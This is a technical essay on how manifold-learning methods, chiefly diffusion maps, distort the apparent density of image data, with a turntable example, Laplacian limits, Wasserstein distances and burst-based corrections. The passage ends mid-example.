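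For example, suppose the ball on a steady turntable is given a new label, $\psi = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\theta$, with angles in radians. $\psi$ advances 1.5 times as fast as $\theta$ at the front and half as fast at the back. Measured in $\psi$, the density of the ball's positions has a single peak at the back, furthest from the camera, where it is three times as high as at the front. Shifting the angle inside the sine moves the peak to any other position.

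Le Lan and Dinh proved a similar result for any number of variables. Rescaling a single coordinate can give each point any chosen density, provided the densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum.

Assuming that the distribution of the underlying variable is known fixes the spacing on a loop, but not when there are two or more variables. If the angle on a loop is uniformly distributed, a tenth of the photographs must cover a tenth of a turn, which determines every angle apart from the starting point and the direction. For two or more variables, Le Lan and Dinh constructed maps that exchange the densities of two chosen points but leave the overall distribution unchanged. They change coordinates so that the data are evenly spread, then rotate a small disc containing the two points by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the disc's rim. This moves points around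 without crowding them, so knowing the overall distribution can't rule it out.

The images alone don't determine the underlying variables, but an assumption about the measurement map can make them recoverable. Nelson and colleagues call a model's representation structurally identifiable if training recovers the variables that generated the data, and statistically identifiable if repeated training runs merely agree with each other. They prove that an encoder and decoder that reconstruct the data perfectly can recover the underlying variables, up to a rigid motion and some error, if the measurement map and the decoder both come close to preserving small distances. The error depends on how far the two maps depart from this condition, so the guarantee is weakest when the camera is at 10 degrees, which is when the analyst most needs it. Neither the images alone nor agreement between training runs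 shows whether the condition holds.

### What survives relabelling

The share of photographs between two points on the loop stays the same when the points are relabelled, as shares did when heights became percentiles. Two photographs can mark the ends of an arc when nobody knows the angles. If photographs A and B show the ball at 60 and 120 degrees on a steady turntable, counting along the loop shows that a sixth of all the photographs lie between them. Counting can also show whether the arc from A to B holds more photographs than the arc from C to D.

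Relabelling changes which arcs count as equally long, so it does not preserve the location of a peak or the average. On an open path it does preserve the median, because half of the points lie on each side of the middle image whatever the scale.

Someone still has to choose the landmarks that define a share. Le Lan and Dinh observe that a region's probability depends on a deliberate decision about how to divide the space. An analyst who wants to show that a pose is common can always choose A and B further apart. But this choice is visible, which is an advantage over a density, because a reader can look at the two photographs and judge whether everything between them should count as one state.

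Comparing two datasets also works. Suppose that the same camera photographs the same object on Monday and on Tuesday. At any given image, the stretch is the same on both days, so it cancels:

$$\frac{q_{\text{Tue}}}{q_{\text{Mon}}} = \frac{p_{\text{Tue}}/s}{p_{\text{Mon}}/s} = \frac{p_{\text{Tue}}}{p_{\text{Mon}}}$$

*Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow* (2020) proves the version for several variables, where the factors $\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$ cancel in the same way. Because of this cancellation, Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for finding anomalies, though they note that someone has to choose what to compare the data with. If we know the turntable turned steadily on Monday, the ratio gives Tuesday's true density up to a constant factor, so a peak in the ratio is a peak in the true density. The factors cancel only if the stretch is the same on both days,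 so the method fails if anyone moves the camera or changes the light in between.

### Whether any scale is the right one

A sceptic can use the non-uniqueness proof to argue against the whole idea of distortion. If every positive density is the true one under some labels, then calling the horse's peaks false only expresses a preference for labels in degrees.

Degrees are preferable for a turntable because of its symmetry. Any turn carries the table's set of positions onto itself, and no position is special. A natural length scale therefore gives a small turn the same length wherever it starts, which makes length proportional to angle and leaves only the unit to choose. Degrees and radians meet this requirement, but $\psi$ and pixel length (seen from the side) do not. With such a scale, we can ask whether the table spent equal time at every angle, which its symmetry does not determine.

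Physical units can also set the scale where there is no symmetry to do so. An engineer who wants to know where a sliding bead will wear out a bent wire needs the number of visits per centimetre of wire, and can measure the length with a ruler. The right unit depends on the question, however. It is correct to say that a pendulum spends more time per degree near the ends of its swing than in the middle, and also that it spends equal time per second throughout.

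Images have a geometry only after someone has chosen how to compare them. Xu and Singer show that if a distance is smooth enough at short range, exactly one rule for measuring lengths along the manifold agrees with it over small steps. Pixel distance leads to one such rule. A different distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move, generally leads to a different rule, and so to a different density of points.

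The objection holds when neither a symmetry nor a physical question gives a reason to prefer one scale. Donoho and Grimes study cartoon faces that can change smoothly from a frown to a smile. People may agree on the order of the expressions, but there may be no fact about which steps between them are equal. They also consider rectangles of varying width and height, whose size could be described in centimetres or in doublings. Rectangles spread evenly over the doublings from 1 to 16 centimetres are sixteen times as dense, per centimetre, at 1 centimetre as at 16. Without some further purpose, it is a mistake to ask which size is the most common.

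## What diffusion maps keep and what they change

Lederman and Toader chose diffusion maps for the horse photographs partly because, given enough data, the method is invariant to the local density of the points. This means that a photograph's place on the plot does not depend on how many other photographs resemble it. Their plot still had two density peaks that did not exist on the turntable, because photographs that are close together in pixel distance are also close together on the plot.

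### From distances to coordinates

Coifman, Lafon and colleagues (2005), in *Geometric diffusions as a tool for harmonic analysis*, build the embedding from a random walk over the data. The algorithm starts by turning the distance $d_{ij}$ between photographs $i$ and $j$ into a similarity:

$$k_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/\varepsilon}$$

Identical photographs have similarity 1. At a distance of $3\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ the similarity is about 0.0001, so the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ sets how far apart two photographs can be and still count as neighbours.

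Next comes the density normalisation. The sum $n_i = \sum_j k_{ij}$ is roughly the number of neighbours that photograph $i$ has, and the algorithm divides each similarity by the sums at both ends:

$$\hat{k}_{ij} = \frac{k_{ij}}{n_i\, n_j}$$

A row normalisation then turns the results into probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\hat{k}_{ij}}{\sum_l \hat{k}_{il}}$$

Each row of $P$ sums to 1, so $P_{ij}$ can be read as the probability that a random walker at photograph $i$ steps to photograph $j$. Dividing by the row sum cancels the factor $n_i$, leaving only the factor for crowding at the destination. Suppose a photograph sits on the border between two stretches, one with three times as many photographs per unit of length as the other. Without the density normalisation, the walker would step into the crowded stretch about three times as often as into the sparse one. With it, each photograph in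 the crowded stretch has a third of the weight, so the walker goes either way equally often.

The coordinates are eigenvectors of $P$. An eigenvector assigns a number to each photograph. Replacing each number with its average over the walker's next step multiplies the whole list by a constant, the eigenvalue. The eigenvector that assigns every photograph the same number has eigenvalue 1 and carries no information. The eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues vary most slowly from neighbour to neighbour, and Lederman and Toader used the first two of these as the coordinates of their plot. Coifman and colleagues also multiply each coordinate by a power of its eigenvalue, which shrinks the later coordinates.

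### The graph Laplacian and its limit

The graph Laplacian compares the number $f_i$ at a photograph with the average over its neighbours:

$$(\mathcal{L}f)_i = \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\Big(f_i - \sum_j P_{ij} f_j\Big)$$

The graph Laplacian $\mathcal{L}$ has the same eigenvectors as $P$. If the values of $f$ rise steadily along a curve, the neighbours on one side are as far above $f_i$ as those on the other side are below, so $(\mathcal{L}f)_i$ is zero. At the top of a hump it is positive. The graph Laplacian therefore measures bending, as a second derivative does. With many photographs and a narrow bandwidth, $\mathcal{L}f$ approaches $-f''(u)$, where $u$ is distance along the curve. On a higher-dimensional manifold it approaches $-\Delta f$, where $\Delta$ is the Laplace-Beltrami operator, which adds up the second derivatives in perpendicular directions along the manifold.

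Xu and Singer give a version of the limit for a uniform random sample from a smooth, compact manifold of dimension $m$. It requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as the sample size $n$ grows, but more slowly than $n^{-1/(m+2)}$. On a curve, where $m = 1$, a thousand times as many photographs would allow $\varepsilon$ to shrink by a little less than a factor of ten. If $\varepsilon$ shrank much faster, each photograph would have too few neighbors for a reliable average.

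Without the density normalisation, an extra term appears. Let $q$ be the density of data points on the manifold, measured in the chosen distance. The limit is then

$$-\left(\Delta f + 2\,\nabla \log q \cdot \nabla f\right)$$

as Meilă (2025), in *Dimension Reduction from the User's Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, also states. The gradient $\nabla \log q$ points towards more crowded regions, and the term acts as a drift that carries the walker there, because there are more places to land. The walker lingers in crowded regions and seldom crosses sparse ones, so the leading coordinates change little across the former and quickly across the latter. That helps with clustering: Coifman and colleagues note that when the data form two separate clusters, the first coordinate tells them apart. But it also means that uneven sampling alters the shape of the embedding.

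Dividing by $(n_i n_j)^\alpha$ instead of $n_i n_j$ gives a family of methods in which the factor 2 becomes $2(1-\alpha)$, so the density term vanishes at $\alpha = 1$. Coifman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 1/2$ for data from a system that moves at random in an energy landscape, such as a simulated molecule, because the walk then reproduces the system's own slow motions. Two analysts who both report using "diffusion maps" may therefore have used methods that respond differently to density.

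### Why the crowding remains

*Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates* (2025), a study of simulated molecules, explains the division by saying that the normalised data set "behaves as though it were sampled via the uniform distribution" on the manifold. This is easy to misread, because it is true of the random walk but not of the points on the plot.

If we delete every other photograph from a crowded stretch of the loop, the density normalisation gives more weight to those that remain, so they stay almost exactly where they were on the plot. The stretch is still half as dense as before, because the normalisation corrects for the effect of sampling on the points' positions but doesn't change how many points there are.

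This is useful when the measurement map is faithful. If the turntable paused at one angle under an overhead camera, the photographs would cluster at the correct place on an undistorted loop. The neighbour count $n_i$ uses pixel distance, so in the side view it can be high either because the table paused or because the picture changes slowly at that pose. Dividing by $n_i$ removes the influence of $q$ on the walk but cannot separate the two causes.

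### Any closed curve becomes a circle

For a closed curve, the limit is simple enough to solve. Let the curve have total length $L$. The coordinates must satisfy $-f'' = \lambda f$ and return to their starting values after a distance $L$. Apart from the constant, the solutions with the smallest $\lambda$ are

$$\cos\frac{2\pi u}{L} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi u}{L}$$

Together they place each photograph on a circle at the angle $2\pi u/L$, so equal lengths of the curve become equal arcs, however the curve twists through pixel space. Coifman and colleagues state that any closed curve of finite length becomes a circle "on which the density of points is preserved". This excludes the idealised pictures with perfectly sharp edges, whose curve has infinite length, but not pictures made of pixels.

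The glowing ball on the steady turntable shows what this preserves. Seen from an elevation of 30 degrees, the local stretch is about 1.30 times the average at the front and back and 0.65 times at the sides. The density of photographs on the circle therefore ranges from about 0.77 times that of an even spread at the front and back to 1.54 times at the sides. The quarter turn centred on the front fills 108 degrees of the circle and the one centred on a side fills only 72, although both contain the same number of photographs.

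In this limit, every camera elevation above zero gives the same circle, and only the spacing of the points changes. A clean circle is therefore no evidence that the camera is faithful. Ideally, the two cameras that filmed the horse would have produced identical circles with differently spaced points.

The result also depends on the rule for choosing neighbours. Many programs link each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, instead of letting similarity fall with distance at a fixed bandwidth. Meilă warns that this is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and that the Laplacian then no longer approaches the Laplace-Beltrami operator when sampling is uneven. If every photograph on a loop has equally strong links to about five neighbours on each side, the links don't reflect the gaps between photographs, and the eigenvectors space the photographs almost evenly round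 the circle. This would remove the horse's false peaks, but it would also remove the real peak produced by a turntable that paused.

### Crowded ends on an open curve

Lederman and Toader point out that their loop was especially benign because a loop has no boundary. With an open curve, the embedding step alone can distort density.

Suppose that an overhead camera photographs the horse while the table makes a single half turn at a steady speed. Equal turns now change the picture by equal amounts, so the photographs are evenly spaced along a path of length $L$ in pixel space. The walker cannot go past either end of this path, and as a result each coordinate levels off there, with $f' = 0$. The slowest-varying solution is

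$$x = \cos\frac{\pi u}{L}$$

Near the ends, $x$ hardly changes as $u$ grows, so the points bunch up. The outermost tenth of the range of $x$ (a twentieth at each end) holds about 29% of the points, while the middle tenth holds about 6%. A reader who assumed that this density matched the data would wrongly conclude that more images were taken near the first and last positions of the horse's turn.

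Plotting a second coordinate adds no information and can distort the density further. The next eigenfunction is $\cos(2\pi u/L)$, which equals $2x^2 - 1$, so the points lie on a parabola. Meilă lists such "horseshoes" among the artefacts of spectral embeddings. The ends of the parabola stay crowded. If both coordinates have the same scale, the middle is also about twice as dense as the places roughly a quarter of the way in from each end, which creates a third false peak.

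Combining eigenfunctions can straighten this out, but only for someone who knows what to aim for. The true position is a weighted sum of them:

$$u = \frac{L}{2} - \frac{4L}{\pi^2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi u}{L} + \frac{1}{9}\cos\frac{3\pi u}{L} + \frac{1}{25}\cos\frac{5\pi u}{L} + \cdots\right)$$

Using the first two cosines reduces the share of points in the outermost tenth from 29% to 22%, and adding more terms brings it closer to the correct 10%. However, *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) points out that this kind of approximation is informative only if one already has the target embedding. Here, the weights of 1, 1/9 and 1/25 come from knowing that the data lie on a segment.

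### What the theorems guarantee

Diffusion maps preserve the topology if they use enough eigenfunctions. In *The embedding dimension of Laplacian eigenfunction maps*, Bates (2016) studied how many are needed for a smooth embedding, in which distinct points stay distinct and no direction collapses. For closed manifolds (compact and without a boundary) of total volume 1, he found a sufficient number that depends only on the dimension, a lower limit on the curvature, and a lower limit on the injectivity radius, which is roughly the distance within which shortest paths from a point remain unique. The theorem does not guarantee that two or three eigenfunctions, as many as a plot can show, are enough.

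Preserving distances requires more than preserving topology. Tewodrose (2020), in *A Survey on Spectral Embeddings and Their Application in Data Analysis*, reviews a theorem that Bérard, Besson and Gallot proved in 1994. They used infinitely many eigenfunctions, multiplied each by $e^{-\lambda t/2}$, and rescaled the result. As the time parameter $t$ approaches zero, the lengths of curves in the embedding approach their lengths on the original manifold, with a leading error proportional to $t$ and dependent on the curvature. Portegies later showed that, given bounds on curvature, injectivity radius and volume, a small enough $t$ and a large enough finite number of eigenfunctions can bring the local stretch as close to 1 as desired. *Data-driven Efficient Solvers for Langevin Dynamics on Manifold in High Dimensions* (2020) says that this number is probably much larger than the number needed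 to preserve topology alone, and therefore uses an embedding that is not isometric.

These theorems do not cover the horse's half turn because its path has endpoints. Every eigenfunction levels off there, so adding more eigenfunctions narrows the distorted stretches but never corrects the scale at the endpoints.

Even a nearly isometric embedding of this kind preserves lengths along the manifold, not straight-line distances across the embedding space. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that for small $t$, all points lie at roughly the same distance from the origin, and distances in the embedding follow geodesic distances only locally. Points too far apart for heat to pass between them in time $t$ lie at right angles as seen from the origin, so all such pairs are about the same distance apart.

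Coifman and colleagues describe their embedding as approximately isometric with respect to diffusion distance, which is small when many short paths connect two points. Their example is a dumbbell, two wide lobes joined by a narrow handle. The embedding pushes the lobes apart because few paths run through the handle. It also places a point inside one lobe closer to the handle than to the lobe's own edge, because more short paths lead to the handle. Distances in the plot correctly show how easily a random walker moves between points, but they misrepresent the dumbbell's original shape.

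### Losing a whole variable

With two underlying variables, the leading eigenfunctions can miss one of them entirely. Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008) show this in *Manifold Learning: The Price of Normalization* for a flat rectangular strip of width 1 and length $L$. Its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues are

$$\cos\frac{i\pi x_1}{L}\,\cos(j\pi x_2), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \left(\frac{i\pi}{L}\right)^2 + (j\pi)^2$$

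where $x_1$ is position along the length, $x_2$ is position across the width, and $i$ and $j$ are whole numbers from zero. The slowest variation across the width has $\lambda = \pi^2$. If $L$ is greater than 2, both $\cos(\pi x_1/L)$ and $\cos(2\pi x_1/L)$ have smaller eigenvalues and come first. The two-dimensional plot is then the same parabola as for a segment, with every point across the width in one place. More data cannot help, because this is the limit for infinitely many points.

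The change is abrupt in practice too. Goldberg and colleagues ran diffusion maps on two nearly identical grids, one of 81 by 41 points, just at the threshold, and one of 81 by 39. The outputs differed sharply, and the narrower grid collapsed almost to a curve. For more general flat surfaces, bent without stretching, they prove a looser threshold: diffusion maps fail when the points spread more than four times as far in one direction as in the other, under assumptions that include a roughly symmetric distribution. This is by a generous standard, which counts an output as a success even if it stretches or shears the whole surface. They also tested 900 pictures of a globe turned through two angles, and a 30 by 10 strip of those angles. All five spectral methods they studied fix the overall spread of the output in every direction, and they conclude that all five collapse when the data are elongated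 enough.

With images, the ratio is measured in pixel distance, not in the units of the underlying variables, so the camera angle can determine which variable disappears from the plot. Suppose the glowing ball can sit anywhere in a square region of the turntable with one side facing the camera. At an elevation $\alpha$, foreshortening makes the square appear $1/\sin\alpha$ times as wide as it is deep. Below 30 degrees the ratio exceeds 2, and the first two diffusion coordinates both record the ball's left-right position, so the plot omits its depth. The pixel distances still reflect the depth, which appears in a later coordinate.

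Meilă's remedy is to choose the eigenvectors instead of taking the first two. For a strip 3.5 times as long as it is wide, the fourth eigenvector is the first to vary across the width, and plotting it against the first recovers the two-dimensional sheet. This restores the topology but not the density. Both coordinates are cosines, so points crowd towards the edges, and the two effects multiply in the corners. The four corner squares, each spanning 5% of both axes, cover 1% of the plot and hold about 8% of a uniform sample, roughly twenty times as much as an equal area in the centre.

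### Correcting the embedding step

Perrault-Joncas and Meilă (2013), in *Non-linear Dimensionality Reduction*, leave the embedded points in place and correct for the stretching that the embedding introduces. They give each point a metric, a small matrix that converts a step on the plot into its length in the original data.

They obtain this matrix from the Laplacian. If the embedding has coordinates $f^1, \ldots, f^s$, then at each point $p$ they compute

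$$\tilde{h}^{ij}(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\Big[\big(f^i - f^i(p)\big)\big(f^j - f^j(p)\big)\Big]\Big|_{p}$$

and invert the result, using a pseudoinverse if the plot has more dimensions than the manifold. For the segment there is only one coordinate, $x = \cos(\pi u/L)$, and the formula reduces to $(dx/du)^2$, the squared stretch of the embedding. Its inverse shows how much length each step in $x$ represents. A step at a point one twentieth of the way along the segment counts for about 6.4 times as much as an equal step in the middle. Dividing the number of points by these corrected lengths gives an even density again, except at the very ends, where $dx/du$ is zero and the formula has nothing to invert.

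The method works with the output of any embedding algorithm that converges to a smooth embedding. It also assumes that the data are a random sample from a compact manifold whose dimension is known, and that the plot has at least that many dimensions. It does not work on a plot that has merged distinct states, as the collapsed strip does.

In a test on half of a unit sphere, Perrault-Joncas and Meilă chose two points whose true geodesic distance was 1.571. The corrected diffusion map gave 1.576, an error of 0.7%. The straight-line distance on the Isomap plot was 1.738, which the correction improved to 1.646.

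A second test, on 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which the head turned in two directions and the light moved, shows why such a correction is useful. Perrault-Joncas and Meilă compared three algorithms, and diffusion maps distorted the geometry most, despite being the one method with a theoretical guarantee of consistency. Consistency means that the output settles on a fixed limit as data accumulate, but that limit can be distorted.

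In *Nearly Isometric Embedding by Relaxation*, McQueen, Meilă and Perrault-Joncas use the estimated metric to measure an embedding's distortion, then repeatedly adjust the coordinates to reduce it. Their algorithm can also use more dimensions than the manifold has.

Either method would remove most of the false crowding from the horse's half turn under the overhead camera, but neither would help with the horse seen from the side. In the ideal case, the side view's loop is already a circle whose arc lengths are proportional to pixel length, so the estimated metric is the same all the way round and both false peaks keep their full height.

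## Simulations that change the image distance or add measurements

Correcting the embedding step left the horse's false peaks in place because the unevenness is already in the pixel distances. In simulations, researchers have tried using a different image distance and taking extra measurements around each state. A different distance removes several of the distortions that pixel distance causes, but not the foreshortening that produces the horse's false peaks. Extra measurements can also remove the foreshortening, but only under a condition that is easy to overlook.

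### Moving brightness instead of comparing pixels

The Wasserstein distance treats the brightness in a picture like sand and measures how far the sand has to move to turn one picture into another. Both pictures must hold the same amount, so the analyst first rescales each to a total brightness of 1. A transport plan then lists the amount $\gamma_{ij}$ to move from pixel $i$ of the first picture to pixel $j$ of the second. The amounts leaving a pixel must add up to its brightness in the first picture, and the amounts arriving must add up to its brightness in the second. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

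$$W_p = \Big(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $|x_i - x_j|$ is how far apart the two pixels are in the picture. With $p = 1$ this is the earth mover's distance. With $p = 2$, long moves cost more.

When a spot of light moves by $\delta$, one plan shifts all of its brightness by $\delta$. No plan has a shorter average move, because the centre of the brightness has to move by $\delta$. The distance is therefore exactly $\delta$, whether or not the spot's old and new positions overlap, so it does not level off as pixel distance does. It is also $\delta$ when the spot has sharp edges, so the local stretch exists without any blurring.

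The same argument works for any shape that slides without turning, so Wasserstein distance gives an even loop for the long bar that a machine carries round a circle, where pixel distance gave a ratio of 3.2. It also removes the false impression that narrow white squares are more common than wide ones, because with $p = 2$, widening a square by a small amount $\Delta L$ adds a distance of $\Delta L/\sqrt{6}$ whatever the square's width.

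The rescaling has a price. Two pictures that differ only in overall brightness become identical, so the method cannot recover a lamp that dims.

### How many pictures are enough

In a small sample, saturation can leave a picture with no informative neighbour. For Xu and Singer's disc of radius $r$ on a circle of radius 1, the chance of this for a given picture in a random set of $n$ is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2\arcsin r}{\pi}\right)^{n-1}$$

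This is about 4% for $r = 0.05$ and $n = 100$. It cannot happen with Wasserstein distance, because the distance between two pictures is then the straight-line distance between the centres of their discs.

Xu and Singer also worked out when a new distance $d$ can safely replace the usual one in a graph Laplacian, the matrix behind diffusion maps. They compare $d$ with the geodesic distance $d_g$ on the manifold and give two sufficient conditions. One is that the two distances agree over very short steps, equally well at every point and in every direction. The other limits how quickly $d$ falls short of $d_g$ as points move apart:

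$$d_g^2 - d^2 < K\, d_g^4$$

for some constant $K$ and all pairs closer than some range. When both conditions hold and the sample is uniform, the graph Laplacian converges to the manifold's own Laplacian. Their error bounds also improve when $K$ is smaller and the range longer, which explains why two distances that agree over tiny steps can perform very differently on a few hundred pictures.

Pixel distance, the root of the summed squared differences between pixels, fails the first condition for a sharp-edged disc because it grows with the square root of the displacement. The sum of the absolute differences passes both conditions because it is proportional to the area that changes colour. Wasserstein distance with $p = 2$ also passes both.

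They tested this with a disc of radius 0.75 in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. They drew angles at random, built a graph Laplacian from each distance and applied it to $\sin\theta$, which should give $\sin\theta$ again. The absolute differences converged to the right answer and Wasserstein distance converged much faster, but pixel distance did not converge to it. The two-dimensional embeddings ranked the same way, most visibly in small samples. Larger discs also improved the results for absolute differences, because they overlap over a longer range. The Wasserstein distances in this test came from the exact formula for the disc's centre, so they had no error from dividing a picture into pixels.

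Hamm, Henscheid and Kang (2022), in *Wassmap*, used Wasserstein distances in a version of Isomap and proved that this method recovers the positions of a sliding picture up to a rigid motion. In one test, the images showed a disc of radius 1 at positions on two square grids, ten units apart. The method reproduced both grids and the gap between them. Isomap with pixel distances gave a largely incoherent plot, and diffusion maps placed several different positions on top of one another.

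They also stretched a disc to various widths and heights, which formed a grid measuring 1.5 by 3.5. The theory predicts a copy of the grid at half size, and the plot measured about 0.75 by 1.75. When they rotated an ellipse about a point other than its centre, every method they tried gave a circle, but only theirs gave one of the correct size. They had no proof for rotations. In their last test, on handwritten digits, the classes were easier to separate than with Isomap. Nobody knows the underlying variables of handwriting, so that test cannot show whether the spacing was right.

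Exact Wasserstein distances are slow to compute. According to Hamm and colleagues, comparing two pictures with $n$ bright pixels takes $n^3\log n$ steps or more. The horse photographs had 36,000 pixels each and formed about 60 million pairs, so applying the method to them would require an approximation.

In *Manifold learning with arbitrary norms*, Kileel, Moscovich and colleagues (2020) used a fast approximation of the earth mover's distance. They split each image into wavelets, which record detail at several scales, and added up the weighted absolute differences between the coefficients. Their simulation imitated ATP synthase, an enzyme with a rotating axle, using three-dimensional density maps of 47 by 47 by 107 cells. In 40% of the samples the axle pointed in a uniformly random direction, and in the rest it was within a few degrees of one of three positions 120 degrees apart. They also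 made a noisy copy of the data.

In the clean data, the Euclidean distance between maps grew reliably with the difference in angle only up to about 19 degrees. An embedding built on Euclidean distance therefore needed more than 400 samples before the circle was recognisable, and Kileel and colleagues had to tune the width of the neighbourhood for each sample size. With the approximate earth mover's distance, small samples were enough (the smallest they tried was 25), and the width hardly mattered. For 800 maps, computing the earth mover's distances took 126 seconds, plus 11 seconds for the wavelets, compared with 86 seconds for the Euclidean distances. Discarding the smallest wavelet coefficients cut the 126 seconds to 0.6 on clean data and 25 on noisy data.

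This is good evidence that the choice of distance can determine whether a small dataset shows its topology at all, but much weaker evidence about density. The data were whole three-dimensional maps turning about a fixed axis, so equal turns changed them by nearly equal amounts wherever the turn started. The enzyme was like the horse seen from above in this respect, so there was no uneven stretching for either distance to reveal.

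### Foreshortening remains

The tests with discs and ellipses have the same limitation, because everything in them moves in the plane of the picture. The glowing ball on the turntable also moves toward and away from the camera. The Wasserstein distance between two nearby pictures of it is the distance the spot has moved, which differs from their pixel distance only by a constant factor. The local stretch therefore varies round the loop as before, and with the camera at 30 degrees the points at the sides are still twice as dense as those at the front and back. Wasserstein distance recovers the spot's position in the picture, but equal turns of the table do not move the spot equally far.

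The horse would probably keep its false peaks under the Wasserstein distance as well. A rough stand-in for the horse is a thin, evenly bright rod that turns about its middle, seen from the level of the table. Its image is a line that shortens and lengthens, and the Wasserstein stretch (with $p = 2$) is proportional to the sine of the angle from side-on. Five degrees from side-on, the stretch is less than a tenth of its value when the rod points at the camera. Images from two cameras in different places would still give different most common positions.

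Wassmap would draw the ball's path as it appears in the picture, an ellipse half as tall as it is wide. An analyst who knew that the ball moves on a circle could stretch the ellipse back into one and read off the correct angles. Diffusion maps would turn the same path into a perfect circle, so the analyst would not have this clue.

A new distance can also create uneven density. Kileel and colleagues consider points spread evenly around an ordinary circle, using taxicab distance, which adds up horizontal and vertical displacements. They found that the graph Laplacian then converges to an operator with an extra term, which jumps at the top, bottom, left and right of the circle. Xu and Singer explained this term as the ordinary effect of uneven density. In taxicab distance, a small arc at 45 degrees is about 1.41 times as long as an arc of the same ordinary length at the top, so the points are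 about 1.41 times as dense at the top. They add that a mismatch between the chosen distance and the metric a user considers true is in general unavoidable.

### Changing the images instead

Another way to change the distance is to alter the images before measuring pixel distance. Researchers who study single molecules with X-ray lasers have a strong reason to try this. Each laser flash records the scattering pattern of one molecule in an unknown orientation, and the researchers must work out all the orientations before they can combine the patterns into a three-dimensional structure.

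Winter, Saalmann and Rost (2016), in *Enhancing scattering images for orientation recovery with diffusion map*, studied whether diffusion maps could supply the orientations. They analysed the operator that the graph Laplacian approaches with unlimited data, so any failure would come from the pixel distances and not from the sample. Their simplest case is a molecule of two atoms a distance $d$ apart, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the beam. Up to a constant, the squared local stretch is

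$$g(\theta) = \cos^2\theta\,\Big[\big(8\kappa^2 d^2\sin^2\theta - 1\big)\,e^{-4\kappa^2 d^2\sin^2\theta} + 1\Big]$$

where $\kappa$ is large if the electrons sit tightly around each atom. With tight electrons, the bracket is close to 1 except when the molecule points almost along the beam. That leaves $\cos^2\theta$, the same foreshortening as for the ball seen from the level of the table. With diffuse electrons, the stretch also shrinks towards zero as the molecule turns to point along the beam, because the two electron clouds then overlap on the detector. At $\kappa d = 1/2$, a small turn made 5 degrees from the beam changes the pattern about a fifth as much as the same turn made at 45 degrees. With tight electrons it would change the pattern 1.4 times as much.

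In real molecules, the electron clouds are about as wide as the gaps between atoms. For the protein chignolin, Winter and colleagues compared the nine leading eigenfunctions with the nine functions that make up a rotation matrix. The two sets would span nearly the same space if the method worked, but four of the nine angles between the spaces were about 90 degrees, so much of the orientation was missing from the embedding.

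To fix this, Winter and colleagues multiply each pattern by $\exp\left(k^2/(4K)^2\right)$, where $k$ is the distance from the centre of the pattern and $K$ is a tunable constant. This brightens the outer part, which has roughly the effect of packing the electrons more tightly. If the patterns reached far enough from the centre, some value of $K$ always restored the orientations. They then used those orientations and ten million unmodified patterns to reconstruct chignolin's electron density. Their simulations included plenty of photons, but in an experiment the outer part of a pattern may receive very few, and they warn that amplifying it may mostly amplify noise.

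Even the modified distances need not be isometric. The foreshortening remains, but the leading eigenfunctions are close to known functions of the rotation, so an analyst who knows that the underlying variable is a rotation can convert them into orientations. The same knowledge doesn't help with the horse, because the eigenfunctions on its unevenly spaced circle don't have the right form.

Giannakis, Schwander and colleagues (2010), in *The Symmetries of Image Formation by Scattering*, had earlier reported success with the same protein and diffusion maps. They fitted combinations of nine eigenfunctions to rotation matrices and oriented two million simulated patterns to about the accuracy the resolution required, with as little as 0.04 scattered photons per pixel. This is hard to reconcile with the later failure, although resolution may explain part of the difference, since Winter and colleagues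 found that recovery depended strongly on how far out the patterns reached. Giannakis and colleagues also distinguish the natural metric on orientations from the one that pixel distance induces. They split the induced metric into an average part, which is the same at every orientation, and a correction specific to the molecule.

### Measuring the stretch with bursts

The methods described so far use one image per state. Singer and Coifman (2007), in *Non Linear Independent Component Analysis with Diffusion Maps*, add a burst of measurements around each state to measure how strongly the data there respond to small changes in the underlying variables.

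Suppose that at every position the turntable makes many small random movements with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the camera photographs each one. A small change $dx$ in the underlying variables moves the data point by $J\,dx$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. If the movements are equally wide in every variable and independent of one another, the burst has the covariance matrix

$$C = \sigma^2 J J^\top$$

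The burst is wide where the camera stretches and narrow where it doesn't. Measuring distances in units of the burst's width therefore cancels the stretch. For two data points $y$ and $y'$ with burst covariances $C$ and $C'$, the corrected squared distance is

$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y - y')^\top\left(C^{+} + C'^{+}\right)(y - y')$$

Here $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $C$ in the directions where the burst spreads and ignores the others. This is a local version of the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians use to measure how unusual a point is relative to the spread of a dataset. For a short step, $y - y' = J\,dx$, and the formula gives

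$$d^2 = \frac{dx^\top J^\top (JJ^\top)^{+} J\,dx}{\sigma^2} = \frac{|dx|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The distance no longer contains the Jacobian, so it depends only on the underlying variables. Averaging over both ends makes the error in $d^2$ shrink with the fourth power of the step instead of the third. Singer and Coifman show that using only one end would add an extra drift to the random walk that depends on the camera.

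Suppose the ball is seen from 30 degrees and the bursts have a standard deviation of half a degree. At the front, a one-degree turn moves the image by $0.022R$ in pixel distance, and the burst has a standard deviation of $0.011R$. At the side, both numbers are half as large. The corrected length of a one-degree turn is therefore 2 in both places, so the false peaks vanish when the turntable moves steadily. A peak caused by a real pause in the turntable's motion remains.

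The formula is accurate only for short steps, because it treats the path as straight. Applied to the spot's position in the picture, it measures 10-degree steps to within about 3%, but underestimates a 30-degree step centred on the side by about 20%. The error on long steps matters little in diffusion maps, which ignore long distances, or in a method that adds up short steps.

Singer and Coifman tested the method on 2,000 points spread evenly over a unit square. They observed each point $(x_1, x_2)$ only through the coordinates

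$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2^3, \qquad y_2 = x_2 - x_1^3$$

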